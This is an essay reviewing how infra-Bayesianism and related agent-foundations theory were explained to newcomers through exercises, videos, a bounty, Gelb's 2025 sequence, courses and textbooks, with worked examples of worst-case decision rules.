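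A reader could recover the range of probabilities from the graph alone. A straight line through zero stays on or above the graph only if its slope is between 0.3 and 0.6, and those slopes are the probabilities. In the exercises, readers first prove that the height of a curve of this general kind at each point is the height of the lowest straight line that stays on or above the curve. They then prove that each line corresponds to an a-measure, so any bet's value is its value under the worst a-measure in the set.

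One reader commented on *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* with proofs of most of the problems and ended with "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat." This reader had derived the worst-case rule from a few conditions that don't mention an adversary. Another reader published a complete set of solutions on a blog. These solutions are better evidence of understanding than anything the earlier explanations of infra-Bayesianism had produced, because the readers did more than restate the idea.

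A commenter warned that people without experience of proofs could get stuck on the exercises, or think they had proved something when they hadn't. Appel acknowledged that the first sheet was some distance from much of the later research. He promised to publish the other sheets even if nobody polished them, but LessWrong lists only the first. Another reader asked where to find open problems that a newcomer could realistically work on, and suggested that a citable paper might attract more researchers.

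Three weeks later, Parker and Garrod released the videos, which were mainly for people who wanted to know what the theory is and how it might help with AI alignment. The first four cover background, so that viewers would not have to look up terms. The team spent about 400 hours learning the theory, mostly by working on Appel's exercises, and about 320 hours writing, filming and editing. Kosoy checked parts 5 to 8 for accuracy.

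The 720 hours break even at 36 viewers if the videos save each viewer 20 hours, or at 180 if they save only 4, and 180 is a lot for agent foundations. The series has 140 points on LessWrong, compared with 111 for the introduction to the original sequence. But most of its few comments are thanks, some from people who hadn't watched it yet.

The videos also covered research that was still changing. One explains PreDCA, Kosoy's proposed protocol for aligning an AI system. Parker and Garrod expected parts of that video to be out of date by the time people watched it, and included it only to show how someone might apply the theory.

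No textbook had appeared by the end of 2023. When someone preparing a curriculum asked for a public version of a "living textbook", Appel recommended his exercises, which he described as basically the textbook's exercise section. The exercise sheet is therefore the only one of Demski's planned outputs that clearly appeared. People on a fellowship did much of the work on it.

### Infra-Bayesianism as a game

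John Wentworth offered the cash prize in March 2023, in *$500 Bounty/Contest* (Wentworth, 2023). He suspected that Kosoy and Appel had rederived a lot of ordinary game theory in needlessly abstract language, and he wanted someone to translate it back.

On his reading, an infra-Bayesian agent is playing a game against an adversary whose gains are the agent's losses. The agent chooses a policy π. The adversary then chooses an environment *e* from a set *B*, where an environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of what happens under each policy. The agent's problem is to find

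the maximum, over all policies π, of the minimum, over all *e* in *B*, of the expected utility of π in *e*

The "maximum" is the agent's move and the "minimum" is the adversary's.

Suppose a street trader can sell umbrellas or ice cream, and the adversary can make the chance of rain either 20 or 60 per cent. Umbrellas earn 6 on a wet day and 1 on a dry one, while ice cream earns 2 on a wet day and 5 on a dry one. The table shows the expected earnings for these invented numbers.

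| Chance of rain | Umbrellas | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 50%, by mixing | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the trader has to pick one product, ice cream is better because it guarantees 3.2, while umbrellas guarantee only 2. But the trader can do better by choosing at random, with a 37.5 per cent chance of umbrellas. This earns 3.5 on average at either chance of rain.

The adversary can also choose at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If he picks 20 per cent a quarter of the time and 60 per cent the rest of the time, the overall chance of rain is 50 per cent, and the trader cannot earn more than 3.5. Other mixtures can produce any chance between 20 and 60 per cent, which is why *B* is convex. The matching figures of 3.5 are an example of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

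The game also makes it easier to see why an agent that follows the theory's update rule sticks to its original plan. A player who has chosen a good strategy for the whole game has no reason to abandon it halfway through if the strategy already allowed for what has happened.

Wentworth wanted a similar account of as many of the theory's main definitions and results as possible. For each result, he hoped to learn whether game theorists already had a theorem that served the same purpose. He would also pay for an explanation of where his reading failed. According to one commenter, Kosoy had said in person that the reading basically worked and that she had a result showing the equivalence.

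### The rules and the money

Entrants had about five weeks, until the end of April, to post an explanation on LessWrong and tell Wentworth about it. He would divide the money according to his own "highly-subjective judgement". In 2022 he had avoided offering bounties because he didn't want to judge the results. Now he worried that a well-meaning person would write something quite different from what he wanted and expect to be paid.

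He therefore entered the contest himself, with three paragraphs explaining the agent's move, the adversary's move and the reason for convexity. If no other entry added anything useful to these, his would win and he would pay nobody. This set a public minimum standard, though a low one for anyone who understood the theory.

Wentworth thought $500 was probably too little for the work involved, and invited other people to contribute. Pledges of $200, $500, $200 and $80 brought the total to $1,480. Someone who had looked closely at the theory then told one contributor that it might not be very insightful. The contributor kept the pledge but expected to be disappointed.

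None of the entries did exactly what Wentworth had asked. He awarded 75 per cent of the money, or $1,110, to David Matolcsi for *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023).

### The winning explanation

Matolcsi starts with ordinary learning theory and the problem of non-realizability. An agent's regret in a world is how much worse it does there than the best policy for that world. The agent learns successfully if its expected regret is low in every world among its hypotheses, but this guarantees nothing about other worlds.

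In his example, an agent has to predict a sequence of bits, and its hypotheses cover everything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could produce. The real sequence begins 111011100110. It has a 1 in every square-free position (one not divisible by any square number above 1) and a 0 everywhere else, and no machine with a fixed amount of memory can produce it for long.

The agent could therefore have a flaw that makes it guess every bit of this sequence wrong, and its regret in the worlds it considers would hardly change, because the sequence almost never occurs there. Every fourth bit is a 0, a pattern that any sensible learner should notice, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the agent will benefit from it.

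An infra-Bayesian agent instead imagines that Murphy, the malevolent opponent, controls the world within certain laws, and the agent tries to learn those laws. One possible law is that every fourth bit must be 0 and Murphy can choose the others. The best policy under this law is to guess 0 on every fourth bit, which guarantees that a quarter of all guesses are right.

Suppose the agent has the flaw. Under this law, Murphy could show it the square-free sequence, and it would get far fewer than a quarter of the bits right, so its regret would be high. But some policies provably have low regret under every law of this type. An agent with such a policy cannot have the flaw, and in the long run it gets at least about a quarter of the bits right.

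The agent may still never learn the pattern. The theorem allows it to always guess 1, which would be right for about 61 per cent of the square-free sequence but wrong on every fourth bit. Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with the result. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that a wrong guess on one bit might make others easier to predict and that the agent's overall performance is what matters.

Wentworth called Matolcsi's introduction the best conceptual explanation of infra-Bayesianism he had seen. It was the only one he knew of that used a significantly different conceptual frame from the original, which he thought readers very much needed. Kosoy and Appel start with sets of probability distributions and say how an agent should value them, whereas Matolcsi starts with an opponent and asks what limits that opponent, so the reason for the sets is clear before they appear.

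However, Matolcsi used no mathematics, whereas Wentworth had wanted someone to connect the game to the existing definitions. A reader who understands Murphy's laws still can't tell what an a-measure is or work out an update. The explanation also left out some details that the mathematics would have made clear. Matolcsi wrote that random guesses would never succeed against an unconstrained Murphy, and a reader asked whether this meant Murphy could predict the random numbers. Murphy can always make the guess wrong if he chooses each bit after it, but if he chooses first and knows only the policy, a random guess succeeds half the time.

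A reading group that discussed the post complained that Matolcsi had not tried to explain convexity and asked for a one-paragraph summary. He replied by quoting the paragraph where he had explained it. The group had also discussed whether someone could trick an infra-Bayesian agent into taking bets that are certain to lose money overall. Matolcsi was fairly sure that nobody could, because an agent that is unsure whether a probability is above or below 50 per cent may refuse an even bet on either side.

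Most of the winning entry was an abridgement of a more technical post that Matolcsi had published in February, before Wentworth announced the bounty. On LessWrong, the earlier post is a 31-minute read with 9 points, while the abridgement is a 9-minute read with 66 points. Many more people seem to have liked the shorter version, though the publicity from winning must have helped.

### What explaining the theory revealed

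Matolcsi had studied infra-Bayesianism as a mentee and came away with serious doubts about it. In February, he published a mostly critical review on the same day as his technical post. In the winning entry, he told Wentworth that he didn't know of many major results to explain. He also doubted that worst-case reasoning would solve the original problem, because Murphy's laws might need to be as impossibly detailed as the full world descriptions they were meant to replace.

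Kosoy replied that there were theorems, and the two argued over what should count as a result. Matolcsi compared the theory to complex analysis, which has many beautiful internal theorems but became widely studied because it also answered outside questions, such as how prime numbers are distributed. He thought infra-Bayesianism had answered few outside questions, and that people believed it had answered more. A group of young researchers had once asked him whether they could combine several competing scientific theories into one infra-Bayesian model.

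She answered that the distinction depends on the question someone starts with. If the aim is a mathematical theory of agents, a theorem about how well an infra-Bayesian agent learns is already part of the answer. Weak results about simple cases may also be necessary steps towards much stronger ones. This is a fair defence of the research, but Matolcsi's point still matters for distillation, because a newcomer deciding whether to study a theory needs to know what it can do now.

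On the day he posted the winning entry, Matolcsi also published *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (Matolcsi, 2023). The monotonicity principle comes from infra-Bayesian physicalism, the version of the theory in which an agent describes the universe from outside. An agent that follows the principle acts as if no event, including someone's suffering, could have negative value.

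Matolcsi's argument depends on the assumption that each extra copy of an identical bad experience adds less badness than the one before. For example, if one computer runs a perfect simulation of someone being tortured, a second computer running the same simulation does not seem to make things twice as bad.

Suppose that *n* copies have a badness of 100 times the square root of *n*. The first copy adds 100. But the agent assumes the worst about every part of the universe it hasn't observed, so it may believe that a million copies already exist, perhaps inside quarks. Another copy then adds only about 0.05. If creating that copy would give a child an ice cream worth 1, the agent should create it. The pleasure counts in full because the agent, being pessimistic, doesn't assume that copies of the pleasure already exist.

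Kosoy replied that the conclusion also depends on assuming that anything at all might be happening somewhere unobserved. Infra-Bayesian physicalism includes this assumption for its useful mathematical properties, but nobody knows whether it is necessary. Her reply narrows the criticism, because an infra-Bayesian agent with better information about the unobserved parts of the universe would not have to assume they are full of suffering.

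Kosoy already knew about the principle and considered it a serious problem. Matolcsi added an argument that the problem might extend beyond physicalism, and wrote it so that people who didn't know the mathematics could discuss it. One of them claimed that an agent that always assumes the worst would consider any horrible act an improvement. Matolcsi defended the theory, pointing out that such an agent soon learns that the chair in its room is not broken and has no reason to break it.

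Another commenter argued that Murphy is a poor guide in a world that is already worse than chance. In a minefield, for example, random damage tends to improve things by setting off mines. The commenter suggested an opponent who pushes everything towards disorder instead of the worst outcome. LessWrong also lists a 2025 post by Marcus Ogren on a non-monotonic version of physicalism, so researchers were still working on the problem that year.

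### Two more rewrites

On 1 August 2023, after the bounty's deadline, a user called Lorxus posted *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a 28-page document of about 12,000 words. Lorxus described it as the minimum they might have submitted for the bounty.

Lorxus blamed the original's difficulty on unclear or missing notation, philosophical problems throughout the text, and mathematics that grew denser as it went on. Appel and Kosoy have since said that the original sequence uses obsolete notation, so the complaint about notation was reasonable. In *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, Lorxus replaced most of the notation and promised a dictionary for people who wanted to read the original afterwards. Readers still needed basic topology, linear algebra and some measure theory.

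One reader who knew a little linear algebra could follow neither the original nor the rewrite. The reader guessed that the agent keeps a set of probability distributions, removes any that turn out to be impossible, and acts on the worst one left. They suspected this was wrong but couldn't say why. The guess is close, though it leaves out how the agent treats distributions that the evidence makes unlikely but not impossible, which is the reason for the update rule.

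Another reader asked for a one-page summary, arguing that nobody would begin a long mathematical paper without knowing what the theory could do for them. Someone replied with a good summary, in which an agent might bet on rain at odds that make sense if the chance of rain is at least 10 per cent, and against rain at odds that make sense if the chance of a dry day is at least 75 per cent. At any odds in between, it would refuse both bets. The person who replied understood the basic idea well enough to explain it but had failed to get through the longer accounts.

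Much of the remaining discussion was about measure theory. Lorxus had mentioned in the post's introduction that no reasonable method can assign a size to every set of numbers, and a reader asked what this meant. Several replies discussed the proof, including a correction to Lorxus's first attempt. A passing remark about the prerequisites thus took up effort that could have gone into infra-Bayesianism itself.

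In September another user, CarolusRenniusVitellius, posted *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (2023) for readers at about the level of a high-school probability class. It contains simple calculations for readers to try, with answers at the back. After setting it aside for some time, the writer published it "80%-baked", with an unfinished answer sheet and possible mistakes. Lorxus recommended it to people who found *Untangling Infrabayesianism* too hard. Nobody commented on it on LessWrong, so it is unclear whether it helped those readers.

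Later, a commenter asked Lorxus for an explanation in very simple words. The theory's foundations had changed so much that Lorxus doubted it still made sense to write one, but Lorxus offered a short account of the motivation.

### A salary or a prize?

Wentworth's prize was far too small to pay someone to learn infra-Bayesianism. If a newcomer needed 200 hours to study the theory and 40 to write about it, and had a one-in-three chance of winning the whole $1,480, the expected payment would be about $2 an hour. With the same odds, someone who already knew the theory and needed only 20 hours to shorten an old post could expect about $25 an hour.

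The prize therefore suited Matolcsi, who had already studied the theory, and Wentworth got a good explanation cheaply. But another bounty of the same size would work only if somebody else had paid for the next explainer to learn the theory. The prize also put most of the risk on the entrants, who could spend weeks on a careful translation and receive nothing.

A salary moves that risk to the sponsor, who pays for months of study before finding out whether the person can explain the subject. Salaries work better than prizes for a textbook, since very few people will write one for a chance of winning a prize. Outsiders can't tell whether the money for Demski's job was well spent, because nobody has publicly linked the person who got the job to any particular work.

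The SERI fellowship was a compromise between hiring an explainer and running a contest. It lasted a summer, so the sponsors risked less than an employer would, and the fellows had time to learn the subject. Appel could also correct them as they worked, which contest entrants couldn't count on. The fellowship produced the exercises that readers demonstrably learned from, but it depended on one of the theory's two inventors having time to supervise.

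The proposal to set small paid tasks and then hire whoever did them best would have removed much of the sponsor's risk. The student contest at Berkeley had already shown that small prizes could bring in new writers. For infra-Bayesianism, Lorxus would have been an obvious candidate, having written 28 pages without pay and told readers that job offers were welcome.

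## Textbooks, courses and wikis since 2024

Appel and Kosoy (Diffractor and Vanessa), who invented infra-Bayesianism, now recommend that beginners read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) instead of their 2020 sequence. In a note on the sequence, they say that its notation is obsolete and that teaching was not their main priority when they wrote it. Some of their results still appear only in the sequence.

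Gelb published her five parts between May and December 2025. MIRI commissioned the work, and she continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. This makes it more likely that she filled the job Demski advertised in 2022, but that is still a guess. Kosoy commented on drafts and suggested mathematical examples, so Gelb worked much like an adjunct distiller.

Gelb mainly changed the order of teaching. The 2020 introduction moves within a few pages from sets of probability distributions (credal sets) to sets of more general objects, some with negative probabilities, and doesn't reach learning theory until the end of the third post. Gelb starts with the reasons for the theory and ordinary reinforcement learning, then uses only credal sets for two parts and leaves anything more general to the last part.

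LessWrong estimates that the five main posts of the new sequence take 79 minutes to read, compared with 82 for the three main posts of August 2020. Anyone who checks the mathematics will need far longer for either set. Gelb's proofs take an estimated 24 minutes, compared with 153 for the original proofs, because the simpler setting removes most of the difficult mathematics.

### Why a Bayesian takes a losing bet

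The first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, begins with a forecaster who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias. After *s* heads in *n* tosses, the forecaster assigns a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to heads on the next toss. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, this probability approaches one half, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation.

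Suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. After the first seven tosses, five of which were heads, the forecaster gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight tosses are all tails. The forecaster then lowers the probability of heads to 6/17, but the next sixteen tosses are all heads. The forecaster is most confident in each side just before a long run of the other, and more data does not fix this.

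Gelb's main example is a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, chooses which question to ask. The other player can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet can't change the answer. Whatever he believes about how Omega picks questions, one of the two answers must then seem at least 50 per cent likely to him, so a bet on that answer looks worth at least 5 cents and he always bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong. On average, he loses 47.5 cents a round.

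Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set containing every way in which Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. For any bets she might make, the set includes a distribution in which Omega picks the questions she would get wrong. Her worst case is −47.5 cents if she bets and 0 if she refuses, so she refuses.

This explains what a credal set is for before the reader has to learn any notation, and the sums are easy to check. Gelb calls Bob's losses a Dutch book, which is slightly loose because Bob still wins a quarter of the rounds. The example also favors Ingrid a little. If Omega tossed a coin to pick the question, Bob would make 5 cents a round and Ingrid would make nothing.

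One reader called the post the best explanation they had seen. Another questioned Gelb's claim that an agent can't learn about a world more complex than itself. For example, a learner might have one of two machines that take a network of points and return a number. The first returns the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, and the second returns the size of the largest group with no connections. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can find out which machine it has by submitting five points that are all connected. The first machine would return 5 and the second would return 1.

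The reply was that such cases are contrived. To learn about the real universe this way, an agent would need a searchable list of hypotheses that happened to include an exact description of the universe. That seems sufficient for Gelb's purposes, but the objection is a good one and shows that the reader understood the claim well enough to look for exceptions.

### The same ideas twice

The second part, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, covers standard reinforcement learning theory and contains almost no infra-Bayesianism. Gelb includes only the theory that has a counterpart later, and she uses the later notation for it. When readers reach credal sets in the third part, they already know the purpose of each new definition.

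| Standard theory | Theory with credal sets |
|---|---|
| An environment gives one probability distribution over what happens under each policy | A causal law gives a credal set for each policy |
| A policy's expected loss | The largest expected loss in the credal set |
| Regret is the excess over the lowest loss possible in the environment | Regret is the excess over the lowest loss that any policy can guarantee under the law |
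| A Bayesian has a prior over environments | An infra-Bayesian has a prior over laws |

For example, suppose an agent must guess 1,000 bits one at a time. One law requires every even-numbered bit to be 0, and another requires every even-numbered bit to be 1. Neither restricts the odd-numbered bits. Gelb assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic. The agent may consult a random-number generator, but the generator is part of the environment, where somebody could bias or read it. Murphy can therefore make every guess about an odd-numbered bit wrong, so the best guarantee under either law is 500 mistakes.

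An agent that always guesses 0 makes at most 500 mistakes under the first law and 1,000 under the second, so its regrets are 0 and 500. A better agent guesses 0 for the first even bit and then repeats that bit's actual value. It makes at most 500 mistakes under the first law and 501 under the second. If the two laws have equal prior probability, its average regret is half a mistake, compared with 250 for the first agent. As the sequence gets longer, the better agent's avoidable mistakes become a negligible share of the total, which is what Gelb means by saying an agent can learn these laws.

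Regret compares the agent with the best guarantee, rather than with someone who already knows the whole sequence and so gets the odd bits right too. No agent could come close to that person's performance, so regret measured against it would be high for good and bad learners alike.

The third part also has smaller examples. In one, the distributions that give an event a probability of either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4 don't form a credal set, because an even mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2, which is in neither range.

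### What readers asked

Readers who commented on the third part understood the definitions and wanted to know why Gelb had not chosen others. Three years earlier, one reader commenting on Demski's advertisement had worked through four posts and still could not say what an inframeasure was.

One had been discussing the definition of regret with a colleague, and they asked why an agent has ordinary probabilities for the laws but assumes the worst within each one. In the example with the bits, this means that the choice between the two laws is random, while Murphy chooses the odd bits. Kosoy answered that averaging regret over a prior is standard in learning theory, and that regret measures how far the agent falls short of one that was told the right law in advance. Her own papers don't depend on the averaging, because they bound the regret under every law. An agent could also have a credal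 set of priors over the laws, which would include both approaches as special cases.

The reader also asked what could justify giving probabilities to the agent's hypotheses if the truth lies outside them. Kosoy replied that even if the truth is missing, some law among them is probably a rough description of it. One can imagine starting with a prior over complete descriptions of the world, which are far too complex to use, and replacing each description with a simpler law that leaves out the details.

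Another reader suggested a different way to use credal sets in the definition of regret. Kosoy showed that this would not help with non-realizability. The reader agreed, having become absorbed in credal sets and forgotten their purpose.

Readers also found mistakes. One pointed out that Gelb had described the set of policies as a subset of a larger space, when it should be a quotient, formed by treating some members of the space as identical. The same reader thought another sentence in that passage was unnecessary but, after being told otherwise, found an example that proved it was needed. Under the second part, a reader pointed out that the probabilities in one definition did not add up to 1. Readers caught these small errors because they could follow the text line by line.

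This is good evidence that people understood the posts, although most of it comes from well-prepared readers, since beginners do not usually correct errors in topology. The exchanges show that a mathematically trained outsider can now learn enough infra-Bayesianism to argue about it, which the mathematician who replied to Demski could not do.

### Tigers and Murphy

In the fourth part, Gelb applies credal sets to decisions made over time. In the example, a conservation group decides each year whether to protect a population of Sumatran tigers from poachers or spend the money elsewhere. If the group protects the tigers, the chance that they die out that year is 6 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance could be anything from 8 to 20 per cent, depending on how well connected the remaining groups of tigers are, which is hard to measure.

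The standard tool for such problems is the Markov decision process, a list of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Gelb's version allows a credal set in place of each probability. An agent can still find its best plan in the usual way, by working backwards from the end.

Suppose, using invented costs, that protection costs 5 a year and extinction costs 100. In the last year, protecting the tigers has an expected cost of 5 + 6 = 11, while leaving them alone costs 20 in the worst case, so the group protects them. In the year before, protection costs 5 + 6 plus a 94 per cent chance of facing the last year's cost of 11, or about 21.3. Leaving the tigers alone costs 20 plus 80 per cent of 11, or 28.8, so the group protects them in that year too. If the group knew that the chance of extinction without protection was only 8 per cent, leaving the tigers alone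 in the last year would cost 8, and it would choose that instead.

A larger model might treat well-connected and badly connected populations as separate states. An agent that merges them gets a smaller model with a range of probabilities, and any limit on its losses that it can prove in the small model also holds in the large one. This is probably the clearest practical reason for credal sets in the explanations of infra-Bayesianism. The agent uses them because the full model is too big to compute with, and it knows what it gives up by using the smaller one.

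The fourth part also supplies some of what Wentworth offered a bounty for in 2023. Gelb shows that each of these decision processes is a game in which Murphy picks the probabilities each year from the permitted range. Game theorists call this a zero-sum stochastic game with a single controller, and already had results that apply to it. Tian and colleagues had found an efficient algorithm for such games whose total regret grows no faster than the number of rounds to the power 2/3. Appel and Kosoy later lowered the power to 1/2. When the number of rounds increases from a thousand to a million, the limit on average regret per round falls by a factor of 10 under the older result and about 32 under the newer one.

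Gelb points out that nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the better rate. This question gives newcomers a precise open problem, and a reader of the 2022 exercises had asked where to find one.

### Predictors and termites

Gelb reaches the general theory in the last part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. She replaces probability distributions with what she calls contributions, whose numbers may add up to less than 1. The missing amount is the probability of a logical contradiction.

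This gives Gelb a tidier form of the Nirvana trick. Murphy predicts the agent's policy, and if the agent acts against the prediction, that sequence of events ends with zero loss, which gives Murphy a reason to predict correctly. In 2020 Appel and Kosoy mentioned two ways to reward the agent when the prediction is wrong: an infinite reward, or the highest ordinary reward forever. They considered the second more elegant and closer to learning theory but put off developing it. Gelb teaches a version of this second approach.

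Her best example is a blackmail problem. There is a 1 per cent chance that a house has termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites, and can predict whether the owner will pay, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay.

Evidential decision theory treats an agent's own action as evidence about the world. It recommends paying, because people who get the letter and pay turn out not to have termites. But paying doesn't remove termites. An owner who would pay gets a letter 99 per cent of the time and loses $1,000, and the rest of the time has termites and no letter. The expected loss is $990 + $10,000 = $10,990, compared with $10,000 for an owner who would refuse.

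The table shows how an infra-Bayesian owner reaches the same answer. Each entry is the expected loss, counting zero loss for events that contradict the prediction.

| Owner's policy | If Murphy predicts payment | If Murphy predicts refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Murphy expects the owner to refuse, an owner who would pay loses nothing. The letter comes only if there are termites, in which case the owner pays and contradicts the prediction. Murphy therefore predicts payment, and the owner does better to refuse.

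Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, also recommends refusing. But it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where evidential decision theory does well. Infra-Bayesian agents choose correctly in both problems. They also pay in counterfactual mugging, which agents following either of the other theories refuse to do.

The problem with two transparent boxes is still an exception. Murphy can still wrongly predict that the agent would take both, because the agent can't prove him wrong when the second box is empty. Kosoy's remedy, a little randomness, works in Gelb's version only over many rounds. In a single round, the agent gains nothing by intending to take one box. Suppose the second box is full by accident 1 per cent of the time, and the agent then exposes the wrong prediction by taking only that box. The chance that the prediction is never exposed is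 about 37 per cent over 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent over 500.

Gelb states a condition, called pseudocausality, that separates the problems the theory can solve from this exception. The condition fails when every best policy has a bad counterpart that differs from it only in situations that never arise under the bad policy. With the transparent boxes, one best policy is to take only the second box when it is full and both when it is empty. Its bad counterpart is to always take both, and an agent with that policy never sees the second box full. The other best policy is to always take only the second box. Its bad counterpart is to take both only when the second box is full, which again never happens under that policy. Gelb gives a theorem that, where the condition holds, an agent that does well in her model also does well in the original problem, at least in the long run. This is real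 progress in digesting the idea, because earlier explainers had presented the transparent boxes as an awkward case with a slightly hacky repair.

### What the sequence leaves out

Gelb never explains how an infra-Bayesian agent updates on evidence. In 2020 updating was the whole reason for going beyond credal sets, and it was what Shah, Kirchner and others worked hardest to understand. Gelb instead uses prediction problems to justify going beyond them. Kosoy had said in 2022 that the update rule might not have been necessary, so the omission probably reflects a change in the theory as well as a wish to keep things simple. Readers who want to know how the urn example works still have to read the older posts.

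The older posts also call causal laws "belief functions" and credal sets "crisp infradistributions". They describe agents as maximising their lowest reward, while newer material describes them as minimising their highest loss.

It is unclear whether anyone has built on the sequence. A reader who works with AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, much preferred Gelb's term "semi-environment" to the AIXI literature's "chronological semimeasure". They wanted to adopt it but worried about causing confusion, because their own research assumed the worst about the missing probability, while Gelb's contributions assume the best. The reader also noticed that the computer scientist Joe Halpern had studied objects equivalent to contributions, and asked whether the theories were connected. The reply was that Halpern and his co-author Leung minimise the largest weighted regret, which does not work well for agents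 that have to learn.

This comes close to meeting the second test for a distillation, that specialists use it in their own work. The clearest example so far is that Appel and Kosoy use it in place of their own introduction. The last part has only 16 points on LessWrong, compared with 57 for the first, so the audience for the general theory is probably still very small.

### Kosoy's lectures, reading list and course

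Gelb's sequence is one of several introductions to Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. In October 2024 Kosoy released recordings of lectures she had given to trainees at MATS (formerly SERI MATS). Gelb later credited one of the lectures with helping her write the part of her sequence on prediction problems. The sound is poor, as Kosoy admits, and the lectures leave out infra-Bayesian physicalism.

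Kosoy also has a reading list for people who want to study the subject on their own. For some time she sent it only to those who asked, because she had not read every book on it in full and suspected that some were not the best choice. She eventually published it anyway and invited corrections. She keeps it more or less up to date because she uses it with her own trainees. MIRI's staff, by contrast, had less reason to open their own research guide once they had learned the material.

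*Announcement*, posted by Gergely and Kōshin in January 2025, invited applications for a six-week online course. Gergely Szucs, a mathematician who had worked with Kosoy for two years, gave the lectures. He had written a set of problems for a workshop the previous summer, and the two of them decided to design a course that would teach people to solve those problems. They expected the full course to be long, so they began with a trial of the first portion, which covers standard learning theory and stops before infra-Bayesianism.

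Each week had a one-hour lecture, an hour of discussion and about two hours of problems, for a total of 24 hours over the course. Applicants had to submit solutions to two problems, one fairly easy and one hard, so that participants would have similar levels of skill. Participants paid $200 and got back $25 for each week they attended and the remaining $50 for finishing. Money from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, made the refunds possible.

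These are sensible answers to earlier difficulties. The course gave students a teacher and classmates who could catch faulty proofs, which people working alone on the 2022 exercises had lacked. The refund gave students a reason to keep going. But the course was for people with the skills of a mathematics graduate. A reader with only school mathematics asked what to study first and got a list of three textbooks, on set theory, probability and the theory of computation.

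Szucs and Kōshin reported "a very promising number of submissions" but did not give the number. They have not published how many people enrolled, how many finished or what they did afterwards. In October 2025 Vanessa Kosoy released the recordings, with homework and lecture notes, for people who want to do research on her agenda but lack the background. One of the organisers added that they had no plans for another round. The trial was meant to gauge interest, and there was evidently some, so the organisers presumably lacked the time or money to run it again.

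Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, also asked who would join a mentorship programme of her own, in which newcomers would work alone or in groups on projects from her list. One reader wanted to see the list before spending time on an application. By October she was directing people who felt ready for research to her track in PIBBSS, a fellowship programme. Newcomers to infra-Bayesianism therefore had an introduction, a video course and a fellowship track to apply to, none of which existed when Demski's readers gave up. Nobody has published figures on how many people went from one to the next.

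### A textbook for an older theory

*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Marcus Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, is the closest thing agent foundations has to a standard textbook. It is about AIXI, which acts on its environment from outside, like Alexei, the video game player in *Embedded Agency*. Most of the field's open problems are about agents like Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in.

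Olah and Carter had warned that nobody has the energy to write a textbook that polishes a whole field from scratch. Hutter and his co-authors didn't have to start from scratch, because he had introduced AIXI more than twenty years earlier and had already written a book about it, and the central definitions had not changed. The basic vocabulary of infra-Bayesianism has changed within five years, and its inventors have changed their minds about which objects it needs. The textbook that Appel planned in 2022 would have needed rewriting before many people had finished reading it. A series of posts suits a theory at this stage better, because Gelb can correct a definition the day after a reader objects to it.

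### Dovetail and the good regulator

Altair's group Dovetail has tried to make older results easier to learn, with a wiki and an explanation of the good regulator theorem. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the theorem in 1970 with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. It sounds like the proof agent foundations needs, that anything that controls the world must contain a model of it.

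The theorem establishes something more modest. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by the outcome's entropy. For example, a room's temperature might depend on whether the weather is cold or mild and whether the heater runs on high or low. In this example, high in cold weather and low in mild weather both give 20 degrees, while the other combinations give 10 and 30. A heater that always matches its setting to the weather keeps the room at 20 degrees, while one that sometimes picks at random does not.

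The proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes produces different outcomes in the same weather, it could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces one outcome for each kind of weather. It might still switch needlessly between two settings with the same effect, but the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed setting for each kind of weather. Here, calling the regulator a "model" means only that it has these fixed settings.

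The simplest good regulator is a heater stuck on low in a perfectly insulated room, where the low setting gives 20 degrees whatever the weather. The heater counts as a model of the weather even though it doesn't respond to it. The good regulator theorem requires only that the temperature be steady, not that it be pleasant.

A student could follow every step of this proof and still come away with the wrong idea, because the hard part is judging whether the definitions capture the concepts they are named after. This makes agent foundations awkward to teach, if Altair was right in 2025 to place it somewhere between mathematics and science. Teachers have to train students' judgement about definitions, but they can't assess it by checking proofs, as in a mathematics course, or have students test the definitions by experiment, as in a science course. That judgement is easier to teach in conversation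 than in a wiki.

Dovetail also runs a fellowship, which provides more of that conversation. It does not seem to have published a retrospective on what its fellows went on to do, so readers cannot compare it with the SERI fellowship or the course.

### Language models

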